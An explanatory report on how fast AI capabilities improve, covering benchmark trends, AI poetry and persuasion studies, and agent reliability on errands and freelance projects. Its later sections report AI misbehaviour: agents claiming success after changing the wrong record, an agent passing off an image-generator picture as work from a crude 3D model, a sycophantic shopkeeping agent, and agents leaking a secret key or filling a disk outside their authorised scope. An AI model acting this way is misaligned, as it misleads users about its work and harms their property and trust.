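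The MIT study also can't rule out sudden gains on single tasks. Raters saw only one answer from each of five models to each example, so the data don't show whether a model that failed an example would fail it every time or only sometimes. A gradual rise in the average could still consist of thousands of small jumps at different times.

### Whether progress has sped up

Even if progress is gradual, it can get faster. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for this in four measures, mostly with data from 2023 onwards. One was the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon. Another was the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score by estimating each test's difficulty and each model's ability together, based on which models do well on which tests. The index can cover much more than METR's software tasks, but its points have no everyday meaning, as hours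 do. Epoch AI built the other two measures as indexes, one from several mathematics tests and one from WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

The researchers tried eight kinds of curve on each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. A more flexible curve can nearly always fit old data, so they compared the curves by how well they predicted later results. They fitted each curve to the earliest models, checked its predictions for the following six months, then added another model and repeated the process.

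On three of the four measures, the straight line did worse than curves that speed up. A pair of straight lines, one for ordinary language models and one for reasoning models, fit best. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump in 2024 and then improved two to three times as fast as the ordinary ones. Progress looks fairly steady before and after that jump. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, and Epoch AI couldn't determine an exact rate of growth.

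WeirdML showed no acceleration. Models get five attempts at each problem and can't use outside tools, and developers haven't focused on training for these conditions. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would have been hard to detect.

The three measures that sped up all depend heavily on programming and mathematics, where developers can reward right answers automatically, so they don't independently confirm the acceleration. It may not extend to poetry or social critique, because no program can check whether an elegy is moving or a political argument is fair. It could extend to errands, at least where a program can check whether the agent ordered the right thing.

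### A jump on one test

The steepest recent rise came on ARC-AGI-3, a test that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. It puts an AI system into small game-like worlds without instructions, where the system has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all of them. According to the foundation's figures, the best score at release was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

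Scores rose from almost nothing to well over half in half a year, which is sudden by any ordinary standard, though the July score shows an intermediate stage. The 62.7% comes from the foundation's standard harness, the code that connects a model to the test, and is the fair score to compare with those of other companies' models. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a different harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in its context. A jump can therefore come from the software around a model as well as from the model itself.

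The Epoch Capabilities Index rose more gradually than scores on ARC-AGI-3. It went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, compared with a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. At these rates, the index gains seven or eight points in six months, while ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in the same length of time.

A sudden jump on one test and a steady rise on an index of many tests can both be accurate. If a test's problems are all about equally hard for AI, scores stay near zero until models reach that level and then rise quickly, even if the underlying ability is growing steadily. An index smooths this out because models reach that point on different tests at different times. Developers may also have worked on this kind of problem after the test showed how badly their models did. In that case, the jump shows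 how fast a weakness can disappear when companies decide to fix it, not how fast it would disappear without that effort.

Forecasts based on steady trends can miss such jumps. One group of researchers used data from 2019 to April 2026 to predict the length of tasks a model could do without writing out any reasoning. Their median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, the same researchers estimated that Astra's horizon was probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly every task in their collection, but even the low end is about twice their forecast for 2028.

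## How human-like the poetry and social critique are

Researchers can test how good AI poetry is in several ways, and what they learn depends on the method. They can have readers guess whether a person or a machine wrote a poem, ask readers which poems they prefer, or ask experts whether a poem is good. They can also collect many poems from the same system and check whether the poems keep repeating the same few ideas.

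A poem can pass one of these tests and fail another. Most readers may enjoy a greetings card verse and believe a person wrote it, while a poetry editor finds it dull. Even a poem the editor admires is less impressive if the system writes nearly the same one for everyone who asks.

### Guessing who wrote the poem

*The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (Marklová, Vinš and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier guessing tests and reports a new one on Czech poems. *Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) reports one on Hebrew poems. Random guessing would be right half the time.

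| Published | What wrote the machine poems | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | A small neural network | 46% of AI poems, 51% of human ones |
| 2018 | Deep-speare, a network built to handle rhyme and metre | 53% |
| 2021–2022 | GPT-2 | about 50% to 66% |
| 2024 | GPT-3.5 | 46.6% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, in Czech | 45.8% |
| 2026 | GPT-4 after seven months of coaching, in Hebrew | 51% |

This test doesn't seem to measure how well machines write, because even with the early systems of 2017, readers did no better than chance at spotting the machine's poems. Two years later, Gwern still found very few of GPT-2's poems worth keeping. The test may be easy to pass because readers expect poems to be puzzling, so a line that makes no sense doesn't reveal that a machine wrote it. In some of the experiments, people also picked out the machine's better poems. The table therefore can't show whether the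 ability to write good poetry arrived gradually or suddenly.

Tohar and colleagues put the most work into their machine poet. In each session they explained a principle of poetry to GPT-4, had it write drafts, criticised them and asked for revisions. GPT-4 then summarised the lesson for use in later sessions, so it "learned" without any change to its weights. It chose the pen name Naomi Efron, and a commercial publisher later brought out a book of its poems.

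Fifty humanities students and graduates each read three poems by GPT-4 and three by well-known poets. They labelled 54% of the human poems and 52% of the AI poems as human. With only 300 guesses, the real gap could be anywhere from 18 points higher for the human poems to 14 points higher for the AI poems, so the readers may have had some skill at spotting the machine that the test didn't detect. GPT-4 could write contemporary free verse in Hebrew, but despite the coaching it never learned to keep up a classical rhyme scheme and metre.

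Marklová and colleagues wanted to test the kind of verse likely to flood the internet, so they put in as little work as possible. They gave GPT-4.5 the opening of a published Czech poem, asked for one more stanza, and used whatever it wrote. Their 126 readers guessed at chance level whether a stanza was by AI or a person. Those with a literary background did no better, though only eight were professionals such as teachers or editors. Readers gave lower ratings to stanzas they believed were by AI, but on average they rated the stanzas AI had actually written at least as highly as the human ones.

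### Why readers preferred ChatGPT's poems

The 46.6% in the table comes from the best-known of these experiments, which Brian Porter and Edouard Machery of the University of Pittsburgh published in 2024. According to *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (Davis, 2024), they took five short and not very famous poems by each of ten poets, from Chaucer to the contemporary American poet Dorothea Lasky. They asked GPT-3.5 to write a short poem in the style of each poet and kept the first five results, good or bad. According to the publisher's press release, *AI-generated poetry preferred to human-written verse*, 1,634 people then read ten poems each, five by a poet whose name they knew and five imitations.

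With more than 16,000 guesses, a result 3.4 points below chance is unlikely to be bad luck. The readers seem to have noticed a difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. When they explained their guesses, they complained about human poems not making sense more often than AI poems. Porter and Machery think the readers mistook difficulty for a machine's mistakes.

In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems on 14 qualities, such as beauty, rhythm and originality. Nature Asia reports that people who were told a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 of these qualities than people who were told it was by a human, regardless of who wrote it. People who were told nothing about the author preferred the AI poems. Literary Hub's *On the Report of Poetry's Death* objects that rhyme is easy to recognise and may have tilted the ratings towards ChatGPT.

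These readers weren't experts. About 90% read poetry a few times a year or less, and two-thirds knew nothing about the poet they were given. The more experienced readers didn't guess any better, but there were few of them.

Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, read the whole collection and found the AI poems banal and very easy to recognise. One "Chaucer" imitation was the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Nearly all the others had a regular beat, and most consisted of four-line stanzas with plain rhymes. He proposed classifying a poem as machine-written if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a set of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. This rule is right about 88% of the time. Davis devised it after seeing the poems, which inflates its accuracy, but it also correctly classified as human 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology of human verse.

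So the poems were easy to tell apart, but ordinary readers couldn't do it because they didn't know what to look for. As an example of what they missed, Porter told New Scientist that Emily Dickinson sometimes breaks her rhyme scheme on purpose, and that the imitations of her never did (quoted in Smithsonian magazine's *ChatGPT or Shakespeare?*).

Readers' preferences were a poor guide to quality even before computers wrote poetry. Davis recalls that in the 1920s the critic I. A. Richards gave his students poems without the poets' names. Many students praised a bombastic piece by Alfred Noyes and disliked a sonnet by John Donne. It is still worth knowing what people enjoy on a quick reading, and Davis thinks it can be reasonable to prefer a cheerful, shallow poem. He suspects that more popular poets, such as Kipling or Dorothy Parker, would have done better against ChatGPT than T. S. Eliot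 did.

On this weaker test, readers generally rated human poems above GPT-2's for beauty and emotion, but rated GPT-3.5's above the human ones. These results don't show how sudden the change was, because the experiments used different poems and readers, and none of the experiments in the table tested GPT-3, which came between the two models.

One poet's account suggests more gradual progress. In Snakeskin's *AI and the Future of Poetry*, Robin Helweg-Larsen says that when he asked ChatGPT for a poem in the style of Eliot in 2024, it wrote rhyming couplets. It did much the same for Dickinson, and even with examples to copy, it couldn't write lines of varying length with irregular rhymes. By 2025 it was producing competent pentameter, an unrhymed dialogue and a poem made of broken grammar, and he found them interesting. By then it had also processed his manuscript of 90 poems, so it had more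 information about his taste. But it was no more dependable, and when he asked it to review three of his poems, it made up three and reviewed those instead.

### What trained readers think

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, ran a much harder test, using prose instead of verse. They recruited 28 writers trained at leading American creative-writing programmes. These writers and three AI models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of famous authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated readers then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work.

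The researchers produced the AI passages in two ways. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions as the human writers, along with some examples. They also fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it had to imitate.

| Share of pairs in which the AI passage won | Trained writers: style | Trained writers: quality | General readers: style | General readers: quality |
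|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI with instructions only | 29% | 27% | 51% | 57% |
| AI fine-tuned on the author | 74% | 58% | 80% | 70% |

The top row needs some arithmetic, because Chakrabarty and colleagues give those results as odds ratios. An odds ratio here is the odds that the AI passage wins divided by the odds that the human one does. Every pair has exactly one winner, so if AI wins a share $p$ of the pairs, the odds ratio is

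$$\frac{p/(1-p)}{(1-p)/p}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^2$$

The trained writers clearly preferred the human work for quality, but AI already won about 27% of pairs. That figure comes from taking the square root of their odds ratio, 0.13, which gives odds of 0.36. The odds ratio itself could be misread as a preference of nearly eight to one for humans.

General readers slightly preferred the writing of the AI that had only instructions, as Porter and Machery's readers did, while the trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. The trained writers also agreed with each other far more than the general readers did, which suggests they were responding to something in the text. Part of it was clichés, which fine-tuning mostly removed. An AI detector flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions and 3% of the fine-tuned ones.

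Fine-tuning took AI from losing to winning without a new generation of models, at a median cost of $81 per author. The improvement was in imitation, since each passage copied an existing author's voice and followed a detailed outline. Sustaining a novel is a different task from writing 450 words. The models date from 2024, and their makers have replaced them several times since, so the 27% figure is probably out of date.

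There is less evidence on newer models and actual poems. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) had five Korean literature students rank poems in 40 sets of three by how naturally they read as human work. Each set contained a human poem, a poem GPT-5.2 wrote unaided, and one it wrote with guidance about poetic form. A first place earned two points and a second place one, so equally ranked sources would each average 40 points per judge. The unguided poems averaged 26.2, the guided ones 45.0 and the human ones 48.8. The small gap between guided and human poems could be due to chance, but five judges are too few to show that the two are equal. The rankings also don't measure overall quality, since a poem can read naturally and still be dull.

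AI doesn't seem to work as a cheap substitute for expert judges. For *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models* (2025), two professional scholars of classical Chinese poetry scored 150 AI poems in the style of the Tang dynasty. Their scores for relevance to the theme and authentic language had a correlation of only about 0.3 with AI judges' scores (1 would be perfect agreement). The AI judges were all weak at assessing the genre's strict formal rules, so they were worst at noticing the kinds of faults found in the AI poems.

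### Whether every poem has the same idea in it

Porter and Machery's five Eliot imitations all contained the word "city" or "cityscape", a repetition that someone who read only one of them could not notice. Judging originality therefore requires many samples, which is how Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied it in *Artificial Hivemind*.

Researchers gave more than 70 language models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a metaphor, 50 times each. To compare the answers, they used software that turns a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Two embeddings have a similarity close to 1 if the texts mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For 79% of the combinations of model and request, the model's 50 answers had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different companies' models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82.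 In the best-known example, 25 models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers fell into two visible groups, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers.

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) disputes the measurements. Three of the team had earlier made a similar argument, that "emergent" abilities were often a product of scoring. Two answers to the same request share a topic and a format, so they get a high similarity score even if their ideas differ. Among pairs with clearly different ideas, 20% to 32% still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original data did so two to three times as often, so some real sameness remains, but less than the raw scores suggest.

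They also repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. (Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%.) To summarise such a list, Schaeffer and colleagues calculate an "effective number" of ideas from each idea's share $p_i$ of all the metaphors offered:

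$$N=e^{-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i}$$

If three metaphors were equally common, $N$ would be 3. The value of $N$ was 6.2 for all the answers but 1.9 for the 617 that committed to one metaphor, and 85% of those used the river.

The correction is fair, since there aren't two groups, but the models still don't look very original. One idea is much more common than the others, and much of the variety comes from five models that tend to offer several options in one answer. Answers about time were also among the least varied across the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, which included love, travel and food, so answers on other topics are probably less alike. Changing the prompt made the answers more varied, so users can reduce the problem without waiting for new models.

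Neither team collected metaphors from people, so these results don't show whether AI is less original than humans. Plenty of people would also compare time to a river. The fairest comparison depends on the use. One poet asked for 50 metaphors would try not to repeat herself, but a model answering in 50 separate chats can't know what it has already written, and fifty different people might repeat each other a lot.

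Asking for several drafts and keeping the best helps only if the drafts differ. Ten versions of the same idea may be hardly more likely to include a good poem than a single version.

There is hardly any evidence about whether originality is improving. When Schaeffer and colleagues checked 43 models from the original team's collection, 90% of the answers about time used a river metaphor, compared with 80.5% for the newer models in their own set. But the two sets of models came from different companies and the prompts were worded slightly differently, so the drop may have nothing to do with progress.

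### Persuading people and finding faults

Social critique also involves several abilities. Suppose a city changes its bus timetable. One critic may persuade the neighbours to oppose the change. Another may repeat a familiar, correct complaint, such as that bus cuts hurt people who can't afford cars. A third may notice what nobody at the council had realised, that the new first bus reaches the hospital ten minutes after the cleaners' early shift begins. Someone who can do one of these things can't necessarily do the others.

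Researchers have measured persuasion best. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people for the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and reported them in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They weren't told which kind of partner they had. The table shows how far each group of persuaders moved people's opinions, compared with a chat about a nonpolitical topic.

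| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best of 1,154 people in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They also had good reason to try hard, since they chose the positions, had eight paid hours to research them, and could win up to £1,000. Many later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. The AI led by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it, comparing the debaters each time with the AI in the same experiment, but the improvement was small enough to be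 chance.

The AI's advantage was mostly speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it only tied with the coached debaters, and its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. People were almost completely unable to tell when their partner had given them false information.

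In the fourth experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and canvassers from a British fundraising firm tried to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Claude raised the average donation by 21p and the canvassers by 7p, compared with a neutral chat.

These effects had faded when the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after most of the political conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect the humans' effect or any effect on new donations. A single chat with a persuasive AI is unlikely to make someone a lasting supporter of a cause, though nobody has tested the effect of many chats. All the conversations were in text between strangers, where a fast writer has the biggest advantage. A friend or someone speaking in person might do better.

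Persuasion seems to have arrived gradually. Hackenburg and colleagues note that early systems were on average no more persuasive than people, and that a system described in 2021 couldn't match the professional debaters it faced. Later systems came close to online workers or beat them, and by 2026 AI was beating champions. These experiments had different rules, but they show intermediate stages over about five years.

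None of this requires insight into society. In the political experiments, the researchers gave the AI a position to defend and told it to use lots of information. An AI could win every such conversation by quickly repeating facts and arguments that other people had found.

Language models can clearly reproduce familiar criticism, because the text they learn from is full of it. In September 2020 the *Guardian* published an opinion article by GPT-3 about why people had nothing to fear from AI. Its editors supplied the thesis and assembled the article from the best parts of eight attempts, so it depended on them much as GPT-3's poems depended on Gwern. Two and a half years later, GPT-4 earned a top grade in American history, which also shows a command of arguments that historians already know. Neither the article nor the grade came from a blind comparison with a columnist.

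Neither persuasion scores nor exam grades measure whether a model can find a fault that others have missed. This ability is hard to test because somebody has to establish that the fault is real and that nobody had pointed it out before. A criticism that seems new may come from an obscure blog post that the model saw in training. One possible test would give people and AI models the documents that were public before a scandal broke, and compare how often each group spots the problem. This only works if the model's training text ends before the scandal. The judges would also have to agree on what counts as a fault, which is much harder when the claim is that an entire economy is unfair than when it is that a bus arrives late.

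### Whether a critic needs a life of their own

Some people think AI can't find such faults because it has no life in which to come across them. The hospital cleaner notices the timetable problem because she is the one who arrives late. Feminist philosophers have developed a broader version of this idea, called standpoint theory, which holds that people with little power can often see things about their society that the powerful overlook. They usually add that turning this experience into criticism takes reflection and shared effort. The Bookseller's *Radical technology* makes the related argument that poetry changes in response to the world, while ChatGPT can only imitate what already exists.

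The other side can point out that critics often write about lives they haven't led. Friedrich Engels, the son of a cotton manufacturer, wrote a famous account of how factory workers lived in Manchester. The quality of an argument also doesn't depend on who makes it, and a language model has learned from the complaints of far more people than any human critic could meet.

But Engels visited the workers' streets and talked to people who lived there. His example suggests that a critic doesn't need to have suffered first-hand but does need fresh evidence. A model that has only its training text has no information about the cleaner's bus until somebody writes it down. Interviewing the cleaners might provide it, and the persuasion experiments show that AI can at least hold thousands of conversations with strangers.

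Claims about what AI lacks have also changed as the poems have improved. In examples collected by Helweg-Larsen, a blogger argued in 2023 that AI couldn't match the originality that comes from personal experience. A prize-winning essay in 2024 accepted that AI could connect existing ideas in new ways but denied that it could make a real breakthrough, and a 2025 *New Yorker* article pointed instead to lived experience and moral choice. Helweg-Larsen thinks the critics are becoming less sure of themselves. That is a fair point against anyone who predicted that the poems would be bad, but it doesn't answer people who, like Jefferson in 1949, care whether there was any feeling behind the poem, because blind tests deliberately hide where a poem came from.

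Readers seem to care more about AI authorship in poetry than in argument. They rate a poem lower if they think AI wrote it, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues report that labelling a message as AI-generated hasn't been found to make it less persuasive.

In *A more interesting upside of AI*, the literary scholar Ted Underwood is more hopeful about new ideas. He compares language models to writing, which at first only recorded speech but later made novels and scientific papers possible. He suggests that researchers could train models on different languages, genres and periods, compare the ways of thinking they contain, and look for ways that nobody has tried. He offers this as a possibility, without an example of new social criticism found this way. The river metaphors are a reason for doubt, since models from competing companies mostly produced the same idea, but those models had learned from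 much the same text, unlike the ones he proposes.

Underwood argues that any system for making important decisions develops blind spots and needs independent critics whom its owners can't edit or delete. AI could supply that criticism, but only if somebody else built or controlled it. Anthropic has shown how easily a developer can change what a model talks about. In 2024 it turned up one feature inside Claude, and the model began steering every conversation towards the Golden Gate Bridge. A company could presumably steer a model away from a subject as well. By Underwood's standard, Claude could usefully criticize a city's bus timetable, but it isn't independent enough to be relied on for criticism of Anthropic.

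## How reliably AI runs errands and does household chores

An AI agent running an errand pays a shop or submits a claim itself, whereas in the tests of poetry and persuasion, a person read the AI's text and decided what to do about it. The agent's user therefore needs to know how often it gets the whole job right.

Estimates of AI's reliability vary widely with the tasks researchers choose. The best agents now complete about nine in ten computer tasks that take a person two minutes, but only about three in ten harder tasks that take an hour or two.

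### Two-minute tasks and two-hour tasks

OSWorld tests agents on 369 tasks on an ordinary computer, which they do mostly by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard. The median task takes a person about two minutes. In August 2026, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) listed success rates of 86% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 90.2% for the best system. On phones, specialised agents have come close to the maximum score on simple tasks within one app, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026).

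XLANG Lab, the research group behind OSWorld, released a much harder test in June 2026 and described it in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026). It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses by reading the company's guidelines, filling in an old-fashioned web form, and matching receipts to emails and bank charges. It needs personal details that appear only in an earlier claim. While it works, a new email arrives that changes what it should do. The documents also contain an inconsistency that the agent should ask the user about before submitting anything.

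The agents work on XLANG Lab's own copies of email, banking and chat sites, so no real money is at risk. A language model plays the user and answers the agents' questions from a limited set of facts.

Each task has about 27 checkpoints. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* explains the two ways of scoring them. The strict score counts a task only if every checkpoint passes, and the partial score is the average share of checkpoints that pass. In XLANG Lab's best run, Claude Opus 4.8 had a strict score of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. A finished task earns full credit, so on the tasks it didn't finish, Opus 4.8 earned on average

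$$\frac{0.548-0.206}{1-0.206}\approx 43\%$$

of the credit. Most of its failures therefore can't have been a single forgotten click at the end.

The agents did worse on longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes. None of the models that XLANG Lab compared completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and they all scored zero on longer ones. A calculation like the one for the twenty-step errand would also predict worse results on longer tasks, but the agents rarely had trouble with single steps such as clicking a button or writing code. They forgot conditions in the instructions, missed messages that arrived while they were working, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check the result. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort recovering from and repairing mistakes.

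Longer tasks can't explain the whole gap between scores on OSWorld and its successor. For the successor, XLANG Lab also chose tasks with conflicting records, hidden information and changing circumstances. Someone who only wants to order printer ink will meet fewer of these difficulties, so the successor's 20.6% is too low an estimate for everyday shopping, while OSWorld's 90% is probably too high for an errand that involves several websites.

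### Later scores on the long tasks

AI companies have since reported much higher numbers, but most are partial scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, for example, reports 72.6% for its model, at roughly 40 minutes per task, but the model didn't necessarily finish 72.6% of the tasks. OpenAI also used only the part of the test that runs offline.

Steel.dev's *OSWorld 2*, which tracks published results, had the following scores in late November 2026. The table leaves out systems without a strict score.

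| System | Who ran the test | Strict score | Partial score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Simular Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Snorkel AI | 31.4% | 68.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |

The fairest comparison is between the two Claude models. XLANG Lab tested Opus 4.8, and Snorkel AI, a company that helped build the test, tested Opus 5. Both allowed up to 500 steps, with several actions per step. Opus 5's strict score was about 11 points higher. Even this comparison may not be exact, because the test has had two releases with different tasks and grading.

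Each task is worth nearly one point, so Muse Spark 1.3 and Opus 5 are effectively tied. Meta and Simular also tested their own systems. Anthropic reported a strict score of 41.7% for Claude Fable 5.1 after changing some of the tasks and the grading, so that score doesn't belong in the table.

Sai had the highest partial score but only the third-highest strict score. A user who wants a first draft of a complicated form might prefer Sai because it usually gets further, but the strict score is a better guide for someone who wants to hand over the whole form.

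XLANG Lab's best run, which used Opus 4.8, cost about $72 per task attempted, or roughly $350 per task completed. Simular says its agent costs $15.70 per task attempted, which works out to about $56 per task completed. Neither figure includes the time a person needs to check which tasks the agent completed.

### Giving an agent the same errand again

A single attempt can't show whether an agent that books the right hotel today will do so next week. When Li and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 try each office task twenty times, it succeeded every time on 47.5% of the tasks and in about 36% of attempts on the rest.

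This suggests that a trial period could help. Suppose every errand is either one that the agent always gets right or one that it gets right 36% of the time. Before any trial, there is a 47.5% chance that a particular errand is dependable. If the agent gets it right three times in a row, the chance rises to

$$\frac{0.475}{0.475+0.525\times 0.36^3}\approx 95\%$$

An agent may succeed at an errand on some tries and fail on others. One that gets an errand right nine times in ten would pass the same three-run trial 73% of the time, and then go wrong in about one of every ten uses. The user also has to check the three results carefully, since agents sometimes report success after changing the wrong record. The trial's result may also no longer apply if a shop later redesigns its website.

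Still, an agent with this pattern could be useful for repeated errands, such as a monthly order of the same cat food, well before anyone should trust it with new ones. It is poorly suited to booking travel, because people rarely take the same trip twice.

### Freelance projects

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on larger jobs that clients might pay for. They collected 240 finished projects, mostly by buying samples of past work from freelancers. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements, audio editing and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. They excluded jobs that require talking to the client, which removes one common source of trouble.

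The agent gets the original brief and files. Human evaluators compare its work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the "automation rate".

At the launch in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By the summer of 2026 the rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. That is a rise from 6 projects to 38. (Some news reports, such as The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, gave 16.1% for Fable 5, from a count that didn't yet cover every project.)

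This improvement isn't all due to better models. The early agents had at most $30 to spend on each project. The later ones had $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run, and could work for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent also reviewed their work as a demanding client would, and they then revised it. The jump from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 is easier to interpret, though Fable 5 had three times the budget.

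Nearly half of the failed projects in the early tests were of poor quality, and more than a third were incomplete, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. An agent might deliver a video that stops too early or draw a house whose design changes from one view to the next. Agents succeeded mostly at sound effects, logos, reports and finding data.

A failure can also be hard to see. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. The 3D model the picture was supposed to come from was crude and misshapen. Someone who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work.

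This makes it risky to let another AI check the work. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate matched that of human evaluators on older models. It then passed far too many projects by newer models. For GPT-5.5, it passed 17.9% of projects, while people passed 6.25%. To notice the fake bathroom, the judge would have had to open the 3D file and inspect it, and agents are bad at using that kind of software. A reviewing agent did help the workers improve their projects, but that doesn't mean it can tell when a project is good enough.

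Center for AI Safety researchers found that AI success rates on freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly with the time the projects took people, whereas longer tasks were harder for AI among METR's software tasks and in OSWorld 2.0. The models couldn't transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a trained musician, but they took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming jobs that would take a person hours. Time horizons are therefore a poor way to predict which freelance jobs an agent can do.

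Almost every project in this index is harder than an ordinary errand, so an agent with a low score may still be able to order toothpaste. A high score wouldn't show that an agent could replace a freelancer, because the projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, as Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* In real jobs, people spend a lot of time working out what the client wants.

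### Parties, weddings and a shop

Planning a party doesn't come with instructions, files and a marking scheme, as tests like these do. A January 2026 forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026) listed some tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of being able to do by the end of the year, and some harder ones with about a 20% chance. *Hurtling through 2026* reviews these tasks as of 13 August.

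The easier logistics task was organising a child's birthday party for about 20 guests. The AI would have to find a date, send invitations, track replies, and order food, a cake and decorations within a budget. The forecaster thought that agents could do each part but couldn't find an example of one doing them all, and marked the result as unclear. An agent might have done it without anyone writing about it, or people might not have tried because setting one up is too much trouble and expense for a children's party. The harder task was organising a wedding for 100 guests, and the forecaster was confident that no AI had done so.

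Progress on games was clearer. Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May, and Fable finished *Pokémon FireRed* in June in about 50 hours, close to what a ten-year-old might need. In *Slay the Spire*, a card game in which one bad decision can end the attempt, agents with software built for the game won six of ten attempts at the easiest level but lost all 21 attempts two levels higher.

Finishing *Pokémon* doesn't require much reliability, because a player who loses a battle can try again, as Opus 4.7 did for months. An AI that sends a caterer the wrong order may not get as many chances to correct it.

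The forecaster concluded that mathematics was well ahead of the January predictions, games were a bit ahead, and logistics was roughly on track. This is one person's judgement, made with a lot of help from two AI models, which disagreed about the birthday party. But the order matches the results of the tests above. AI did best where it could check an answer or try again, and worst where it had to deal with many people and couldn't undo its mistakes.

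In spring 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 a long series of errands by letting it run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money, and Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. For a while it also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15, Claude didn't take the offer and said only that it would keep the request in mind.

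When Claude worked as a shopkeeper, Anthropic employees talked it into many discounts. Anthropic suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer models had mostly stopped losing money but were still too eager to please.

### Doing only what the user allowed

An agent can finish an errand and still do something the user never authorised. Its authorised scope is the accounts and files it has permission to use and the actions it has permission to take. Staying within this scope is part of reliability, because someone who asks for a train ticket also expects the agent to leave the rest of their bank account alone.

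XLANG Lab checked some of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks for harmful side effects. One agent uploaded a software project but included a file with a secret access key, which works like a password. Another noticed that the computer had only 398 megabytes of free disk space and then downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, after which the disk filled up. Both agents were only trying to do their tasks, and they could have received full marks if graded only on the finished work.

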